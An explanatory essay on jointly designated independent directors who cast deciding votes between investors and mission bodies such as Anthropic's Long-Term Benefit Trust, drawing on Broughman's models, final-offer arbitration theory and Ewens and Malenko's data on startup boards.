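# Jointly designated independent directors as the deciding vote between investors and mission bodies at AI developers

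## What is a jointly designated director, and when does the seat decide a vote?

A jointly designated director is a board member who can take the seat only if two separate sides agree on the person. Startups that raise money from venture capital funds often use this arrangement. For example, a startup's board might have two founders, two investors and one director whom both pairs accepted. Suppose a larger company offers to buy the startup. The investors want to accept because their fund must soon return money to its own backers, but the founders believe the business will be worth several times as much in five years. The founders and investors split two to two, so the fifth director decides the vote.

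Nadya Malenko, a professor of finance at Boston College, describes this five-seat board as typical in a startup's second and third rounds of financing. The fifth director's vote can also affect stockholders who are not on the board. The NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Voting Agreement* (2025), a model contract from the American venture capital trade association, has an optional drag-along clause, which lets a defined group of stockholders force the rest to join in a sale. If drafters make board approval one of the clause's conditions and the other four directors split two to two, the fifth director decides whether that condition is met.

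Directors who were chosen by the same party and usually vote together form a bloc. When two blocs disagree, the vote that decides the outcome is the swing vote. At some AI developers, one of the two sides is a mission body, meaning a trust, foundation or similar body that has power over board seats and exists to protect a purpose other than profit. The mission body at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the seventh seat on Anthropic's board requires both a nomination by the trust and the consent of a board committee.

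### Four powers over one seat

The company's charter and voting agreement assign the board seats. The charter, which the company files with the state, gives classes of stock the right to elect particular directors. Founders mostly hold common stock, and venture investors hold preferred stock. In the NVCA's sample wording, the preferred holders elect one director, the common holders elect two, and both classes together elect the rest. The voting agreement is a private contract in which the stockholders promise to cast those votes for candidates someone else has chosen.

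A seat is jointly designated when neither side can fill it without the other, however the documents divide the powers to propose and refuse candidates. A nomination right is the power to propose a person for the seat, and a consent right is the power to refuse a person whom someone else proposes. Stockholders have the separate power to elect the director, though the voting agreement may leave them no choice in how they vote. The power to remove the director determines how secure the director is after taking the seat.

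Contracts provide for joint designation in several ways. Under the NVCA form, the other seated directors choose the "Mutual Director" by mutual agreement, so each of them can propose candidates and refuse them. An earlier version of the form gave the choice to stockholders. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Supreme Court Interprets Private Company Voting Agreement* quotes wording that required a candidate "mutually acceptable" to the holders of most of the founders' shares and to the investors' side. Law Insider's *Common use of Board Composition Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from the private equity firm Welsh Carson's investment in the company Labone, under which the investor's representative and the company's directors agree on a "Jointly-Selected Director". The same clause groups that person with the company's own directors as "Non-WCAS Directors", even though both sides made the choice.

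Small changes in wording can change who holds these powers. When Westech Capital raised about $7.4 million, the parties started from the NVCA form but replaced "the holders of a majority of the Shares" with "the majority of the holders" of the preferred stock. The new wording can be read to require a majority by number of holders rather than by number of shares. The agreement reached the Delaware Supreme Court, as Morris Nichols recounts.

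The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter generally lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove a director with or without cause, but if one class of stock elected the director, only that class can do so without cause. Under the NVCA form, all stockholders also promise to remove the Mutual Director if a majority of the people entitled to choose that director votes for removal, even though choosing the director requires all of them to agree. On a full board of two investor directors, two founder directors and the joint director, removal takes three of the other four directors, so neither side can do it alone. But if one founder seat falls vacant, the two investor directors become a majority of the three remaining choosers, and on a literal reading they could have the joint director removed without the founders' agreement. They would then hold two of the three filled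 seats until the founders filled their vacancy.

Every jointly designated seat also needs a fallback rule for the seat and for tied votes when the two sides cannot agree on a person. The NVCA's Mutual Director clause sets no deadline and names no outsider to choose, and vacancies can be filled only by the same agreement. If the governing documents don't cover vacancies, the remaining directors may appoint a replacement, according to H2O's *DGCL Sec. 223*, a page of an open law casebook. If the board is split two to two, both rules leave the choice to the people who disagree.

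### Independent directors, one-sided seats and casting votes

People often call the fifth director "the independent", but that term only rules out certain ties to management or to a major investor, and which ties it rules out depends on the test. The NVCA form excludes affiliates of the company or of any investor, and it defines affiliates to include those in control relationships and people such as officers, directors and partners. A founder's old friend or a former colleague of the investors would still qualify.

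A director's independence also does not establish who had to agree to the appointment. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is Anthropic's lead independent director, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. But before the company's stock-market listing, he held one of the seats that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, posted by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. He can be independent of management and still owe his seat to one side. Independent directors' work also depends on the type of company. In listed companies, they mainly watch managers on behalf of scattered shareholders, whereas Broughman (2010), in *The Role of Independent Directors in Startup Firms*, argued that in a startup they "arbitrate" between the entrepreneur and the investor.

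A director whom one side appoints alone enlarges that side's bloc, whether that side is an investor or a mission body and however distinguished the director is.

A casting vote is an extra vote that one person, often the chair or chief executive, can use to break a tie. Delaware law permits it, since a charter may give some directors more votes than others. It avoids deadlock without anyone having to find and agree on an outsider, but the person who holds it normally belongs to a bloc already. If a founder holds it on a board of two founders and two investors, the founders win every contested vote by three to two.

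### How much power one vote carries

Under Delaware's default rules, a board meeting is valid only if a majority of all directors attend (a quorum), and a measure passes if a majority of those present vote for it. If every director attends, a measure needs three votes on a five-seat board and four on a seven-seat board.

The Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, is a standard measure of formal voting power. When voters join a coalition one at a time, exactly one of them turns it from losing to winning. A voter's index is the share of all possible joining orders in which that voter does so.

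If each bloc on a board split 2-2-1 votes as a unit, no bloc has the three votes needed for a majority, but any two blocs together do, so the second bloc to join always completes the majority. The three blocs can join in six orders, and each is second in two of them, so each has an index of one third. Each bloc's index is also one third on a 3-3-1 board, where a majority takes four votes, so the lone director holds one third of the formal power with one seventh of the votes.

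The index treats all the orders as equally likely and ignores the voters' preferences. The joint director's vote decides the outcome whenever the founders and investors disagree, and only then. If the director always votes with the investors, the two form a single bloc with three of the five votes. That bloc's index is one and the founders' is zero, although the founders still hold 40 per cent of the seats. A director who sided with the investors in nine disputes out of ten would leave the founders nearly as badly off, but the index calculated for three separate blocs would still be one third each.

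Absences also shift power. The table applies the default Delaware rules to a seven-seat board of three founders, three investors and one joint director.

| Situation | Directors present | Votes needed | Who can carry a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone attends | 7 | 4 | Any two blocs |
| Joint seat is vacant, or the joint director leaves the room | 6 | 4 | Founders and investors together |
| One founder seat is vacant, or one founder leaves the room | 6 | 4 | Investors with either of the others |
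| The joint director and one founder are both absent | 5 | 3 | Investors alone |
| All three investors walk out | 4 | 3 | Founders alone |

If the joint seat is empty, a three-to-three vote fails, which favors whichever side wants no change. If a founder seat is empty, the investors still cannot act alone, but nothing passes without them, because the two remaining founders and the joint director have only three votes. The investors' index rises to two thirds and the joint director's halves to one sixth, even though no one's formal rights have changed.

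Recusal, when a director steps aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest, has the same effect as a vacancy if the director leaves the room. A director who stays and abstains still counts as present, which can change the result. In the table's fourth case, if the founder and the joint director stay in the room, the measure again needs four votes and the investors can no longer pass it alone.

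Conflicts of interest can also deprive the joint director of the deciding vote. Delaware law shields a deal in which some directors have a personal interest if a majority of the disinterested directors approves it on full information (approval by disinterested stockholders, or proof that the deal is fair, also suffices). Suppose the investors' fund offers a loan to a company with a 2-2-1 board, and the fund's two directors recuse themselves. The two founders are a majority of the remaining three directors, so if they agree, they can decide the matter without the joint director's vote.

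Anthropic's board had both a vacancy and a casting vote in 2026. According to loops, the company's charter before the listing let the trust elect four of the seven directors and stockholders elect the other three. One of the trust's seats fell empty when Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, and it was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors on each side, and the charter had the chief executive break ties. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, held a stockholder-elected seat, so the trust's directors would have lost a vote that split along those lines unless a conflict of interest kept him from voting.

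### Three interests at an AI developer

Directors' duties when they consider the offer to buy the company depend on what kind of corporation it is. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors who are selling control must seek the highest value reasonably available to stockholders, as Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a broader duty. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires their directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. A director of such a company may therefore have good grounds to vote against the highest bid.

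The balancing duty gives directors wide discretion. A decision satisfies it if the decision is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty, and the people the company affects cannot. Two boards could face the same offer, reach opposite answers and both stay within the law, so it matters a lot who sits on the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that all the main mechanisms of accountability in corporate law push directors toward stockholders' financial interests. The trust is meant to counter that pressure, and Anthropic states that the trust's members have no financial stake in the company.

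That makes three interests where the startup had two. Investors want a return, the mission body wants the company to keep to its stated purpose, and the founders could side with either. Anthropic's prospectus describes its seven co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and they have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. But each of them held roughly 240 million shares before the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion that KSL reported, that stake would be worth tens of billions of dollars, and the fifth that a founder keeps after the pledge would still be worth billions. Founders also tend to want to stay in charge, which can set them against both the investors and the mission body.

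Adding a third bloc to the board can leave the joint director with no voting power. Suppose a seven-seat board has two directors each for the investors, the founders and the mission body, plus one joint director. A measure needs four votes to pass. Any two blocs have four votes between them, while one bloc plus the joint director has only three. If everyone is present and each bloc votes together, the joint director can never change a result, so the index for that seat is zero. The seat decides a vote only when the other six directors split evenly, as they would if one founder director voted with the investors and the other with the mission body.

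Where two such camps do exist, the jointly designated director's vote decides whether the mission is protected on a contested question. A candidate whom both sides accepted may still have come from one side's list, and will rely on the company's managers for most information about the business. The director may therefore lean toward whoever controls the nomination and the information rather than stay neutral.

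## Why would two sides give the deciding vote to an outsider?

Startups often give the deciding board vote to an independent director, even though founders and investors who expect to disagree could give one side a majority. Economists who studied financing contracts mostly assumed that one side or the other would hold control. Broughman (2008) pointed out in *Independent Directors and Board Control in Venture Finance* that this assumption could not explain why startups so often choose an independent director instead.

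The older theory starts from the gaps in contracts. Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, points out that IBM and Microsoft could not have written a contract in 1980 that covered the rise of the internet. Since a founder and an investor can't list every future decision either, they agree in advance on who will decide.

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton built the best-known model of that agreement in 1992. Their investor cares only about cash, while their entrepreneur also cares about private benefits that can't be transferred to the investor, such as the satisfaction of running the company. Hart illustrates the conflict with an entrepreneur who owns 10 per cent of a project and gets private benefits worth $100 from continuing it. If closing the project would save $200, closing is better overall, but the entrepreneur would continue because he would lose the $100 and gain only $20 of the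 savings. If closing would save only $80, continuing is better overall, but the investor would close the project because she ignores the private benefits.

Aghion and Bolton proposed that control depend on events both sides can verify, such as a fall in earnings. The investor takes over when maximizing cash does the least damage, and the entrepreneur decides otherwise. Only one party decides at a time, so their model has no role for a third director.

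### How control by one side leads to holdup

A side that controls the board can extract better terms from a partner who has already invested, which economists call holdup. Suppose investors put $70 million into a startup for 80 per cent of the shares, and the founders keep 20 per cent. A larger company offers to buy the startup for $100 million. The table shows what three possible responses are worth, in millions of dollars, including a money value for the founders' enjoyment of running the company.

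| Choice | Cash for all shareholders | Founders' private benefit | Founders' total | Investors' total | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | 100 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Continue for two years, then sell | 90 | 20 | 38 | 72 | 110 |
| Continue indefinitely | 60 | 30 | 42 | 48 | 90 |

The two-year plan has the highest combined total, but neither side prefers it. If the founders control the board, they can threaten to continue indefinitely. Switching to the two-year plan would cost the founders $4 million and give the investors $24 million more, so the founders can demand up to $24 million for agreeing to it. If they get the full amount, the investors are left with $48 million from an investment of $70 million. Investors who foresaw this would not have invested.

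If the investors control the board, they can threaten to sell now. The two-year plan would cost them $8 million and earn the founders $18 million, so the investors can demand up to $18 million for waiting, which is the whole value of the founders' shares under that plan.

Founders may also be unable to pay enough. As Hart notes, an entrepreneur with plenty of money would not have needed an investor. If the founders in the example owned only 5 per cent, waiting two years would cost the investors $9.5 million, and the founders' shares, worth just $4.5 million, would not cover that loss. The investors would therefore sell at once, even though the two-year plan is worth $10 million more to the two sides together.

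### Broughman's model of the third director

Broughman models a board with one entrepreneur, one investor and one independent director. The same reasoning applies to larger boards if the directors in each bloc have the same interests.

The entrepreneur and the investor sign a contract that divides the future cash and the board seats, and the investor provides the money. Both then learn something that the contract could not have described, such as that a rival has launched a better product. The company has to choose an action in response, and the cash and private benefits arrive afterward. The possible actions range from those that earn the company more cash to those that give the entrepreneur more private benefits.

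The independent director cares to some extent about both parties. Broughman gives the entrepreneur's payoff a weight τ, between zero and one, and the investor's payoff the remaining weight. The director prefers the action that maximizes

τ × (entrepreneur's payoff) + (1 − τ) × (investor's payoff).

If τ is one half, the director is unbiased and prefers the action with the highest total for both sides. Broughman expects directors to have a reason to be impartial, because they want seats on other boards, where both founders and investors can veto them. He also acknowledges that business norms or a close relationship with one party could make the weights unequal.

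The entrepreneur and the investor each propose an action. If they propose the same one, the company takes it. If they don't, the director must pick one of the two proposals. Broughman borrowed this rule from final-offer arbitration.

Suppose the founders in the example propose continuing indefinitely and the investors propose selling now. Continuing is worth $90 million to the two sides combined and selling is worth $100 million, so an unbiased director votes to sell, which leaves the founders with $20 million. The founders would do better to propose the two-year plan, which has a combined value of $110 million. The investors then have no proposal that can defeat it, so they may as well agree.

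Broughman proves that if the sides can choose any point on the line, there is only one equilibrium, a pair of proposals that neither side would want to change on its own. In that equilibrium, both sides propose the action the director prefers. The vote is then unanimous, so someone reading the minutes would see no sign that the third director had made any difference.

The third director weakens both sides' threats. The founders can no longer threaten to continue indefinitely, because the director would vote against them, and the investors can no longer threaten an immediate sale. Together, the two sides still have two of the three votes, so they can agree on something else without the director. But if they can't agree, the company does what the director prefers instead of what one side wanted most.

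A modest bias may not matter if there are only a few options. In the example, the director prefers the two-year plan as long as the founders get between about 31 and 86 per cent of the weight. With a full range of sale dates, any bias moves the director's choice. If the director leans toward the founders, the investors can pay them to accept the action with the highest combined total, but if the director leans toward the investors, the founders may not have enough money to pay for the change.

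The third director can also help a startup raise money. Suppose the founders in the example can offer investors any share of the company. If the founders control the board, the investors can count on getting back at most $60 million, so they will not put in more than that. An unbiased third director raises the limit to $90 million, and investor control raises it to $100 million. Broughman advises founders to keep control if the company needs little money, share it with an independent director if it needs more, and give it up only if no investor will fund the company otherwise.

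These results depend on strong assumptions. Both sides know the director's weights, the director makes no mistakes, and neither side can bribe the director. The entrepreneur and the investor also vote for their own interests despite their legal duties to the company, which Broughman thinks do little to restrain them. Broughman (2010) argued that stronger legal duties could undermine the independent director's role. The combined total counts only the payoffs of the founders and the investors, so it leaves out harm to anyone else.

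### What happens if the director's view is uncertain

Founders and investors usually don't know exactly what the director will prefer, so their proposals stay apart. Researchers worked out how far apart by studying final-offer arbitration. Stevens proposed this procedure in 1966, and Major League Baseball adopted it for salary disputes in 1975, according to *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (Powers, 2015). Stevens thought the fear of losing to the other side's offer would bring the two offers close together. *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* (Farber, 1980) and *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (Brams and Merrill, 1983) showed that a gap remains.

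A short calculation gives the size of the gap. Outcomes can be placed on a scale from 0, the mission side's ideal, to 100, the commercial side's ideal. The mission side offers a, the commercial side offers a higher number b, and the arbitrator picks whichever offer is closer to the outcome she prefers. The mission side therefore wins if her preferred outcome is below the midpoint of the two offers. If the probability of this is F, the average result is aF + b(1 − F).

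If the mission side raises its offer by one point, it gives up a point whenever it wins, which happens with probability F. But it also moves the midpoint up by half a point, so it wins slightly more often, and each additional win is worth the whole gap, b − a. At the mission side's best offer these effects cancel out:

F = (b − a) × f / 2.

Here f is the density at the midpoint, which measures how likely the arbitrator's preferred outcome is to fall close to that point. The same reasoning for the commercial side gives

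1 − F = (b − a) × f / 2.

Both equations hold only if F is one half. The midpoint is then the median of the arbitrator's possible preferences, m, and the gap between the offers is 1/f(m). The offers are therefore

m − 1/(2f(m)) and m + 1/(2f(m)).

If the arbitrator's preferred outcome follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, each offer is σ√(2π)/2 from the median, or about 1.25 standard deviations, as Powers also reports. With a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the offers are about 37.5 and 62.5, or 2.5 standard deviations apart. Brams and Merrill found that the offers are at least two standard deviations apart for most common distributions. Even with this gap, each side has moved about 37.5 points from its ideal of 0 or 100 before anyone votes.

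If the arbitrator leans toward the commercial side, so that the mean is 60, both offers rise by ten points, to about 47.5 and 72.5. Each side still wins half the time, so the average result rises from 50 to 60. If the two sides negotiate beforehand and care only about the average result, the commercial side will refuse anything below 60 and the mission side can't expect anything better, so a director's bias can shift the settlement by ten points even if the director never casts a deciding vote.

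Uncertainty about how the director will vote also matters, even when the director is neutral on average. If the standard deviation is 20, the offers are about 25 and 75. If it is 40, the offers are at the two ends of the scale, and the prospect of a vote no longer moderates either side. A director with a small but well-known bias may therefore produce more moderate proposals than a neutral stranger.

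The formula assumes that each side's loss grows in proportion to the distance from its ideal. People who especially dislike extreme losses make more moderate proposals. Broughman gives an example in which the director's preferred action is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. The two sides then propose 1/4 and 3/4, instead of the 0 and 1 that the formula above would give. Each side expects a payoff of 11/16 from a vote but would get 12/16 by agreeing on the midpoint, so both have a reason to settle.

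There is some evidence that arbitrators behave as the formula requires. In *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, Farber and Bazerman (1986) asked practicing arbitrators to decide 25 cases. The results strongly supported the idea that arbitrators choose the offer closest to their own view of a fair award. The cases were hypothetical, though, and a company director has more freedom than an arbitrator who must pick one of two offers.

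How a director uses that freedom affects what the two blocs propose. Armstrong (2004), in *A Comparison of Arbitration Procedures for Risk Averse Disputants*, found that if an arbitrator gives both offers equal weight and averages them into the award, each side should make its offer as extreme as possible. A director known for splitting the difference would encourage the same behavior. But a director who proposes her own plan can have the opposite effect. If the options lie along a single line, one bloc will always prefer her plan to the other bloc's and can give her the votes to pass it. Broughman compares the director to the median voter in an election, whose support both candidates have to seek.

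### Does the model fit a dispute over a mission?

A mission body resembles an entrepreneur who owns no shares, in that it values something investors don't and has no money to pay for it. This helps explain why investors might refuse to fund a company controlled by a mission body, just as they might refuse to fund one controlled by its founders. It also explains why a mission body would prefer an outsider's deciding vote to control by the investors. But parts of Broughman's model don't fit this kind of dispute well.

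The most obvious problem is that the two sides can't easily pay each other to compromise. Founders can give up shares to persuade investors to wait, but a mission body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has none. Investors also can't simply compensate its members for accepting a more dangerous product, because the members are there to protect other people. The sides can still make other trades, such as the investors' directors accepting longer safety testing if the mission body's directors approve a new round of financing. But such trades are harder to arrange than payments, and there may be nothing suitable to trade when a dispute arises. When that happens, a director's bias is more likely to affect the final decision.

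Another problem is that the people who would suffer the harm are not on the board. Suppose delaying an AI model's release by six months would cost investors $50 million and spare the public an expected $200 million in harm. If the director counts the full $200 million, she votes for the delay. But nobody can check that figure in the company's accounts. If she instead considers only how strongly the mission body's directors want the delay, and values that preference at perhaps $30 million, she votes for the release and may sincerely believe she has weighed both sides fairly.

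Her idea of a reasonable proposal may also come from business. The hope of further board seats may keep a startup's director impartial. But few companies have mission bodies, so a director at an AI developer probably depends mostly on executives and investors for her next seat. If so, her preferred outcomes could center on 60 or 70 even if she has no tie to either side, and the mission body would have to make proposals that seem reasonable by commercial standards.

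The mission body's caution could weaken its position further. Farber found that the more risk-averse side makes the more moderate final offer and wins more often, but gets worse terms in negotiated settlements. A mission body that fears a catastrophe may be the more risk-averse side, and it would then concede more than the investors do to avoid the small chance that the director chooses the investors' proposal.

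Some disputes may not have a useful middle option. Broughman assumes that payoffs change smoothly along the line and that the best action for the two sides together is somewhere between their favorites. That can be true of a release date, the length of a testing period or the number of customers who get early access. But a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot take them back. If the only choices are to publish or not, the director has to give one side everything it wants, and Broughman accepts that this happens whenever only two actions are possible.

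The main reply to these objections is that an imperfect compromise may still be better than control by either side. Broughman notes that a third director has a larger advantage over one-sided control when renegotiation is impossible or costly. The lack of money to trade therefore makes both a director's bias and one-sided control more damaging. Suppose an investor majority would choose 100 on the scale and a mission majority would choose 0. If the director's preferences center on 70, with a standard deviation of 10, the mission side would offer about 57.5 and the investors about 82.5. The mission body would prefer even the investors' offer to the 100 that investors would choose if they controlled the board.

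The reply is convincing if the mission body would otherwise be in the minority, or if investors would refuse to fund a company it controlled. It is much weaker if the mission body already has a majority and the company can still raise the money it needs. In that case, accepting the same director would move the average outcome from 0 to 70.

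## What do startup boards show about these directors?

As startups grow, their boards broadly follow the order that Broughman recommends, from founder control to shared control to investor control, so shared control usually gives way to investor control.

Estimates of how many startups share control differ widely. Broughman reports figures from a 2003 study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of more than 200 rounds of venture financing. Investors controlled 25 per cent of the boards and founders controlled 14 per cent. On the other 61 per cent, neither side had a majority and independent directors held the deciding vote.

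A much larger study, Ewens and Malenko's *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (2020), found shared control in only about a third of startups. It traced the boards of 7,780 American startups that raised venture capital between 2002 and 2017. The Journal of Finance published the paper in 2026, after a 2025 revision.

### Who sits on startup boards

Commercial databases often miss founders and executives who sit on a startup's board, so Ewens and Malenko combined several sources. They began with Form D, a notice that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission when they sell shares privately. It lists the directors and marks which of them are executives. They added VentureSource, a commercial database with better coverage of investors' directors, and looked up the remaining people on sites such as LinkedIn and Crunchbase. Their combined data differed from VentureSource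 on who controlled the board in 49 per cent of the yearly observations.

Directors were counted as independent if they were not founders or employees of the startup, or employees, shareholders or partners of its investors. Malenko describes independent directors as "mutually elected" by the two sides, but some of the directors counted may hold seats that one side could fill alone, so the figures may overstate how common jointly designated directors are.

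The table gives the size and make-up of the boards at each round of financing. Executive directors include founders.

| Round | Startups | Average board size | Median investor directors | Median executive directors | Median independent directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7,780 | 3.6 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 4,915 | 4.6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 2,794 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Fourth | 1,478 | 5.8 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

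The 2-2-1 board appears at the second round. Malenko describes it as typical of the third round too, but by then the median number of investor directors is between two and three.

The arrangement is less standard than the medians suggest. Only 36 per cent of startups had shared control at the second round, and some of those had nobody to break a tie, because Ewens and Malenko also count control as shared when investors and executives each hold half the seats and there is no independent director. At the first round, 32 per cent of startups had shared control, but only 18 per cent had an independent director with the deciding vote, and the remaining 14 per cent could deadlock.

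Differences in method may explain part of the gap between the two studies, which also cover different periods. Kaplan and Strömberg worked from financing contracts, whereas Ewens and Malenko counted the people who held seats. If the founders and investors had agreed to an independent seat but not yet filled it, the contract would show shared control and the list of directors might not, but Ewens and Malenko doubt that this happens often.

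### Why shared control rarely lasts

By the fourth round, investors controlled 62 per cent of boards. Ewens and Malenko also followed individual companies from one financing year to the next. Of the startups with shared control, 64 per cent still had it in the next financing year, 31 per cent had moved to investor control and 5 per cent to founder control. Once investors had control, they kept it 89 per cent of the time. If those rates stayed constant, about 46 per cent of startups with shared control would have it two financing years later, and 48 per cent would be under investor control.

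One extra seat can cause the change. Suppose a new investor joins a 2-2-1 board, so that investors hold three of the six seats. A measure now needs four votes. The founders and the independent director have only three, so they can no longer pass anything the investors oppose. The investors need one more vote to act, which can come from either a founder or the independent director. The independent director's Shapley-Shubik index falls from one third to one sixth, although the terms of that seat haven't changed. If a founder then leaves and nobody fills the seat, the investors have three of the five votes and the index falls to zero.

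Startups can prevent this by adding another independent director along with the new investor. On a board with three investors, two founders and two independent directors, the founders and independent directors can outvote the investors four to three. Ewens and Malenko found that startups typically add an independent director when they add an investor director, apparently to avoid deadlock or a loss of control. But investors evidently still gain control before long.

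Part of the shift happens because founders own less of the company after each round. Ewens and Malenko estimated the founders' remaining stake from the share new investors bought in each round. Even after they accounted for this stake and the amount raised, investor control was 34 percentage points more likely at the fourth round than at the first. They suggest another reason is that a startup depends less on its founders' ideas and knowledge once it has a product to sell.

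The need for money also matters, and the study tests its effect with something close to a natural experiment. In 2006 Amazon Web Services introduced cloud computing, so startups in some fields no longer had to buy expensive hardware. Ewens and Malenko compared early boards in those fields with early boards elsewhere, before and after the change. Founder control rose by about 7 percentage points in the affected fields relative to the others, and investor control fell by about the same amount. These effects were large relative to the whole-sample averages of 36 per cent for founder control and 29 per cent for investor control. However, the comparison tests who controls the board and doesn't isolate the effect on tie-breaking directors.

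Founders also came to control a larger share of boards over the whole period, as venture capital became more plentiful. Investors controlled the board after the second round in 60 per cent of startups that first raised money in 2003, but in only about 25 per cent of those that first raised money in 2013. The share controlled by founders almost doubled, while the share with shared control hardly changed.

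An AI developer that needs ever more money for computing power is in the opposite position from the startups that benefited from cloud computing. If its investors bargain as venture investors do, they will press for another board seat at each large funding round. A jointly designated director who casts the deciding vote today may then lose that power at the next financing, unless the charter fixes how many seats each side has.

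### Are tie-breaking directors more common where conflict is likelier?

If startups appoint a third director to settle disputes, they should do so most often when they expect disputes. Ewens and Malenko tested this with investors' records of replacing chief executives. They calculated the number of chief executives replaced per company in each investor's portfolio and picked out the quarter of investors with the highest rates.

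Startups with at least one of these investors in the first round were 7.5 percentage points more likely to have an independent director and 3.5 points more likely to have one with the deciding vote. The averages were 37 and 18 per cent, so both effects are increases of about a fifth. The estimate for the deciding vote is fairly imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 6 points.

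Past relationships had the opposite effect. If an investor had already backed a company started or run by the same founder or chief executive, the startup was about 4 percentage points less likely to have a tie-breaking independent director, but just as likely as other startups to have an independent director of some kind. This fits a mediating role better than an advisory one, since people who trust each other may still want advice but have less need for someone to break ties. Ewens and Malenko add that a startup that only wanted advice could set up an advisory board or invite a non-voting observer.

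These estimates come from regressions that account for the year, the industry and the startup's home state. Some versions also account for the investors' experience, which reduces the 3.5-point effect to 2.9 points. But startups and investors choose each other, so the results don't establish cause. Founders who take money from an investor with a record of replacing chief executives may be less experienced and need more help from an outsider. The investor may also want an independent director because a neutral vote would make it easier to remove the founder later.

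Kaplan and Strömberg had a different explanation for shared control. They thought independent directors would probably side with the investors as the founder's performance declined. The third seat would then work like a performance clause, shifting control from founders to investors if the company did badly. Broughman objected that this works only if the board has just two options, with no room for compromise, but he acknowledged that the existing data fit both explanations.

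The two explanations have different consequences for a mission body. A director who looks for compromise might support a shorter delay to a risky product regardless of the company's finances. But a director who sides more with the investors when results are poor would be least likely to support any delay when the company was short of money.

### Directors' ties to investors and founders

The study's test for independence covers only current affiliations, so Ewens and Malenko also searched for past connections through investments, board service or jobs in the venture capital industry. They found one for 20 per cent of independent directors at the first round and 30 per cent at the fourth. Most of these connections were to investors. Only 1 per cent of independent directors had a connection to the company's founders or executives.

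Ewens and Malenko then counted each connected director as a member of the side that the director already knew. By this stricter standard, most of the startups with shared control still had it, but 10 to 13 per cent had investor control and 1 to 3 per cent had founder control.

The method may exaggerate this imbalance, because the databases record investors' deals and board seats but not a founder's friendship with a former classmate. However, when Ewens and Malenko checked a small random sample for educational, employment and social ties, they found no relevant ones they had missed.

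In Malenko's detailed results, independent directors who joined before investors took control of the board were less likely to have dealt with either side before. About 73 per cent of all independent directors joined before that point, and those without past connections were about 6 percentage points more likely to have done so. Malenko claims more broadly in the summary that independent directors who join early are less likely to have such connections, but those who joined at least five years after the first venture financing were about as likely to lack them as those who joined sooner. Investors may choose people they know once founders can no longer stop them, although the data can't confirm that this is the reason.

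Early and late directors also have different careers. About a quarter of the independent directors had founded a company, and these founders were 6 percentage points less likely than others to join late. Those who had served on the board of a listed company were almost 10 points more likely to join late. Both differences are considerable, because only 12 per cent of independent directors joined late.

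Ewens and Malenko suggest that former founders make good mediators because their sympathy for entrepreneurs can offset investors' influence over appointments. Later in a startup's life, independent directors seem to focus more on giving advice and preparing the company to go public. As they neared their exit, 35 per cent of the startups that went public added an independent director, compared with 15 per cent of those that were acquired. Listed companies generally need a majority of independent directors, so some of these appointments probably had little to do with mediation.

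Ewens and Malenko give several reasons to think that independent directors don't simply follow investors. The directors owe legal duties to the company and all its stockholders, which the paper illustrates with the Delaware judgment in *Trados*. Startups also usually pay them in common stock, the class that founders hold, rather than preferred stock. Few seem to have a career as directors to protect, since at least three quarters of those in the sample held only one board seat.

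That last fact also weakens Broughman's argument that these directors are impartial because they hope for further seats. If most directors never serve on a second startup board, that hope gives them little reason to please founders or investors. But the sample leaves out many startups, so some of these directors probably held other seats.

### How contracts provide for a joint choice

Contracts offer more direct evidence that founders and investors choose the third director together. Broughman collected data on 54 startups for his 2010 article on Silicon Valley boards and his 2013 paper, *Independent Directors and Shared Board Control in Venture Finance*. In the 2010 article, he argued that the companies used several methods to find an unbiased director. With only 54 companies from one region, the data illustrate these methods better than they show how common each one is.

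Broughman describes two common types of clause. Some contracts require founders and investors to approve the director unanimously, which lets a single person block a candidate. Others require separate majority votes of the common and preferred stockholders. This protects each class as a whole, but an investor with a small holding can be outvoted within the preferred class.

Under the current model agreement, NVCA (2025), the other directors choose the independent director, so investors without a board seat and founders who have left the board have no direct say. The agreement's ban on affiliates covers other funds with the same management company or investment adviser, so an investor can't give the seat to a partner at a sister fund. But many of the directors in Ewens and Malenko's data who had past connections could still qualify.

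Choosing the independent director jointly also doesn't guarantee that the seat will keep the deciding vote. NVCA (2020), an earlier edition of the model agreement, explains in a drafting note that a company's bylaws typically let the board set its own size, though the charter may limit changes. Without such a limit, three directors on a 2-2-1 board could vote to add a seat over the other two's objections. The founders might still have to approve every candidate for the independent seat, but that right would protect them much less if investors filled the new seat. A founder or mission body that wants to protect the deciding vote therefore needs a veto over changes to the board's size as well as over the candidate.

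Contracts also reveal little about how the two sides find a director. According to *The First Outside Director* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020), founders, managers and investors largely determine who joins a startup's board, after talking to their advisers. They decide when to bring in an outsider, and there is no standard process for doing so.

### Evidence from disputes and company sales

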